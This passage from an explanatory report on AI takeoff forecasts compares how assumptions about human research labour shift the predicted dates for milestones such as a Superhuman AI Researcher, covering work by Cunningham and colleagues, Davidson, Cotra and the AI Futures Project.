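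They do not know why the original model underestimated the acceleration. They tried changing the model's parameters and structure, but reached no strong conclusion and call the analysis highly preliminary. In the simulations that match METR's estimate, AI usually has more research taste than in the simple extrapolation, which may be part of the reason. In the median case, AI already matched a median human researcher in September 2026. If these simulations are right, AI may have taken over some of the judgment that the earlier forecasts left to people.

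Zvi Mowshowitz considers the revision too large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz also thinks forecasters should have updated months earlier on what the companies were already saying about their own pace.

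All the AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies do not substantially slow down on purpose, so the forecast does not cover a rule requiring human work. Such a rule might not change the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher much, because that milestone concerns what AI could do if a company let it. Its main effect would be to delay every later milestone, because the company would have AI capable of replacing its researchers but would still be waiting for people.

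### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues derive their 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration from three quantities, which have to multiply to more than 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is 1/β in the small model's notation, and their growth rates imply a value of 1. They derive the third quantity from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that an equal gain in efficiency adds the same amount. The second quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to raise research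 effort at Anthropic by roughly that much.

Their 9% estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its coding agent in February 2025, and studies from that time did not clearly show any uplift. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift, which over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. To meet the threshold, research effort would have had to grow about tenfold instead.

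The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their uplift, and point out that labour is only part of research. If labour became four times as productive and α is 0.55, research input rose only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point. But the figure is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful, so the effect of the latest point could be far higher.

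A shortage of people could push the feedback loop's strength back down. As a company adds AI labour, each addition contributes less if it has to wait for human work. Suppose human and AI labour are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and contribute equally at first. If AI labour grows tenfold while human labour stays fixed, AI's share of labour's elasticity falls from 50% to 9%. A feedback loop that had 120% of the strength it needed would then have only 22%. With a Cobb-Douglas function, the loop would keep its strength, so a forecaster who uses one is assuming that a shortage of people cannot weaken the loop in this way.

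They also describe how acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose training depends on two algorithms, each using its own share of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If both use the same amount at first, perfecting one would at most double overall efficiency. The second algorithm would become a personnel bottleneck if only people could improve it. Progress would look self-sustaining during the initial spurt, just as the versions of the small model with different human shares look alike in their first half-year.

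If the threshold is not met, the feedback loop cannot sustain acceleration by itself, but progress could still speed up because companies are also buying chips and hiring. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give no date, and their calibration cannot be used to estimate how many months a personnel limit would add. They suggest an inexpensive way to get better inputs for models that can estimate dates and delays. AI companies could ask their managers how much faster research would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would give rough values for α and ζ and show whether they sum to 1.

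### Comparing the changes in date

Davidson's 2023 takeoff report comes closest to a published test with a personnel switch. Its best-guess takeoff lasted about 12 years with human effort alone and about five with AI automating research along the way. This ratio of 2.4 is a little below the figure of about three in the small model and in Kwa's model with a 55% labour share. But automation in Davidson's simulation also affects hardware research and the wider economy, so people in AI labs account for only part of the seven-year difference.

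Dates from different models are not directly comparable because the models use different milestones. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that when a forecast is only a few years out, changing the definition of the milestone can easily double or triple the median. Cotra defines full automation as the point at which dismissing a company's entire technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. A Superhuman AI Researcher might not meet this standard, because AI without people could make faster progress than people without AI but still be much slower than the two together.

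Cotra defines an earlier milestone, "adequacy", as the first time AI could make any progress without people. In the small model, a company with a human-only elasticity above zero has not even reached adequacy, because removing all the people reduces research input to zero. The company could still have the world's most capable AI if a rule required the human share.

Each row of the table compares two versions of the same forecast. The entries for Kwa's model come from the recalculation with mid-range inputs.

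| Model | Personnel assumption | Compute assumption | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | People do 64% of research labour instead of none | Grows 2.6-fold a year | 2.0 years later |
| Kwa | People do what AI cannot, instead of AI doing everything | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly | 1.4 years later |
| Kwa | Fixed staff with no further automation, instead of AI doing everything | Same | 2.7 years later |
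| Kwa | AI may do at most 90% of tasks, instead of approaching 100% | Same | 4 months later |
| Kwa, with a reader's added bottlenecks | Inputs hold each other back more | Grows on a preset path | Perhaps 2 years later |
| Davidson (2023) | Human effort alone, instead of AI automating research along the way | Grows with spending and better chips | About 7 years later |
| ronbodkin | Unchanged; AI's judgment of real value improves a sixth as fast | Grows 2.8-fold a year | 20 months later |
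| AI Futures Project, August to November 2026 | Unchanged; AI already speeds up progress more than expected | Grows on a preset path | Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher is about a year earlier or more |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Scarce human labour weakens the feedback loop | Fixed | No date given |
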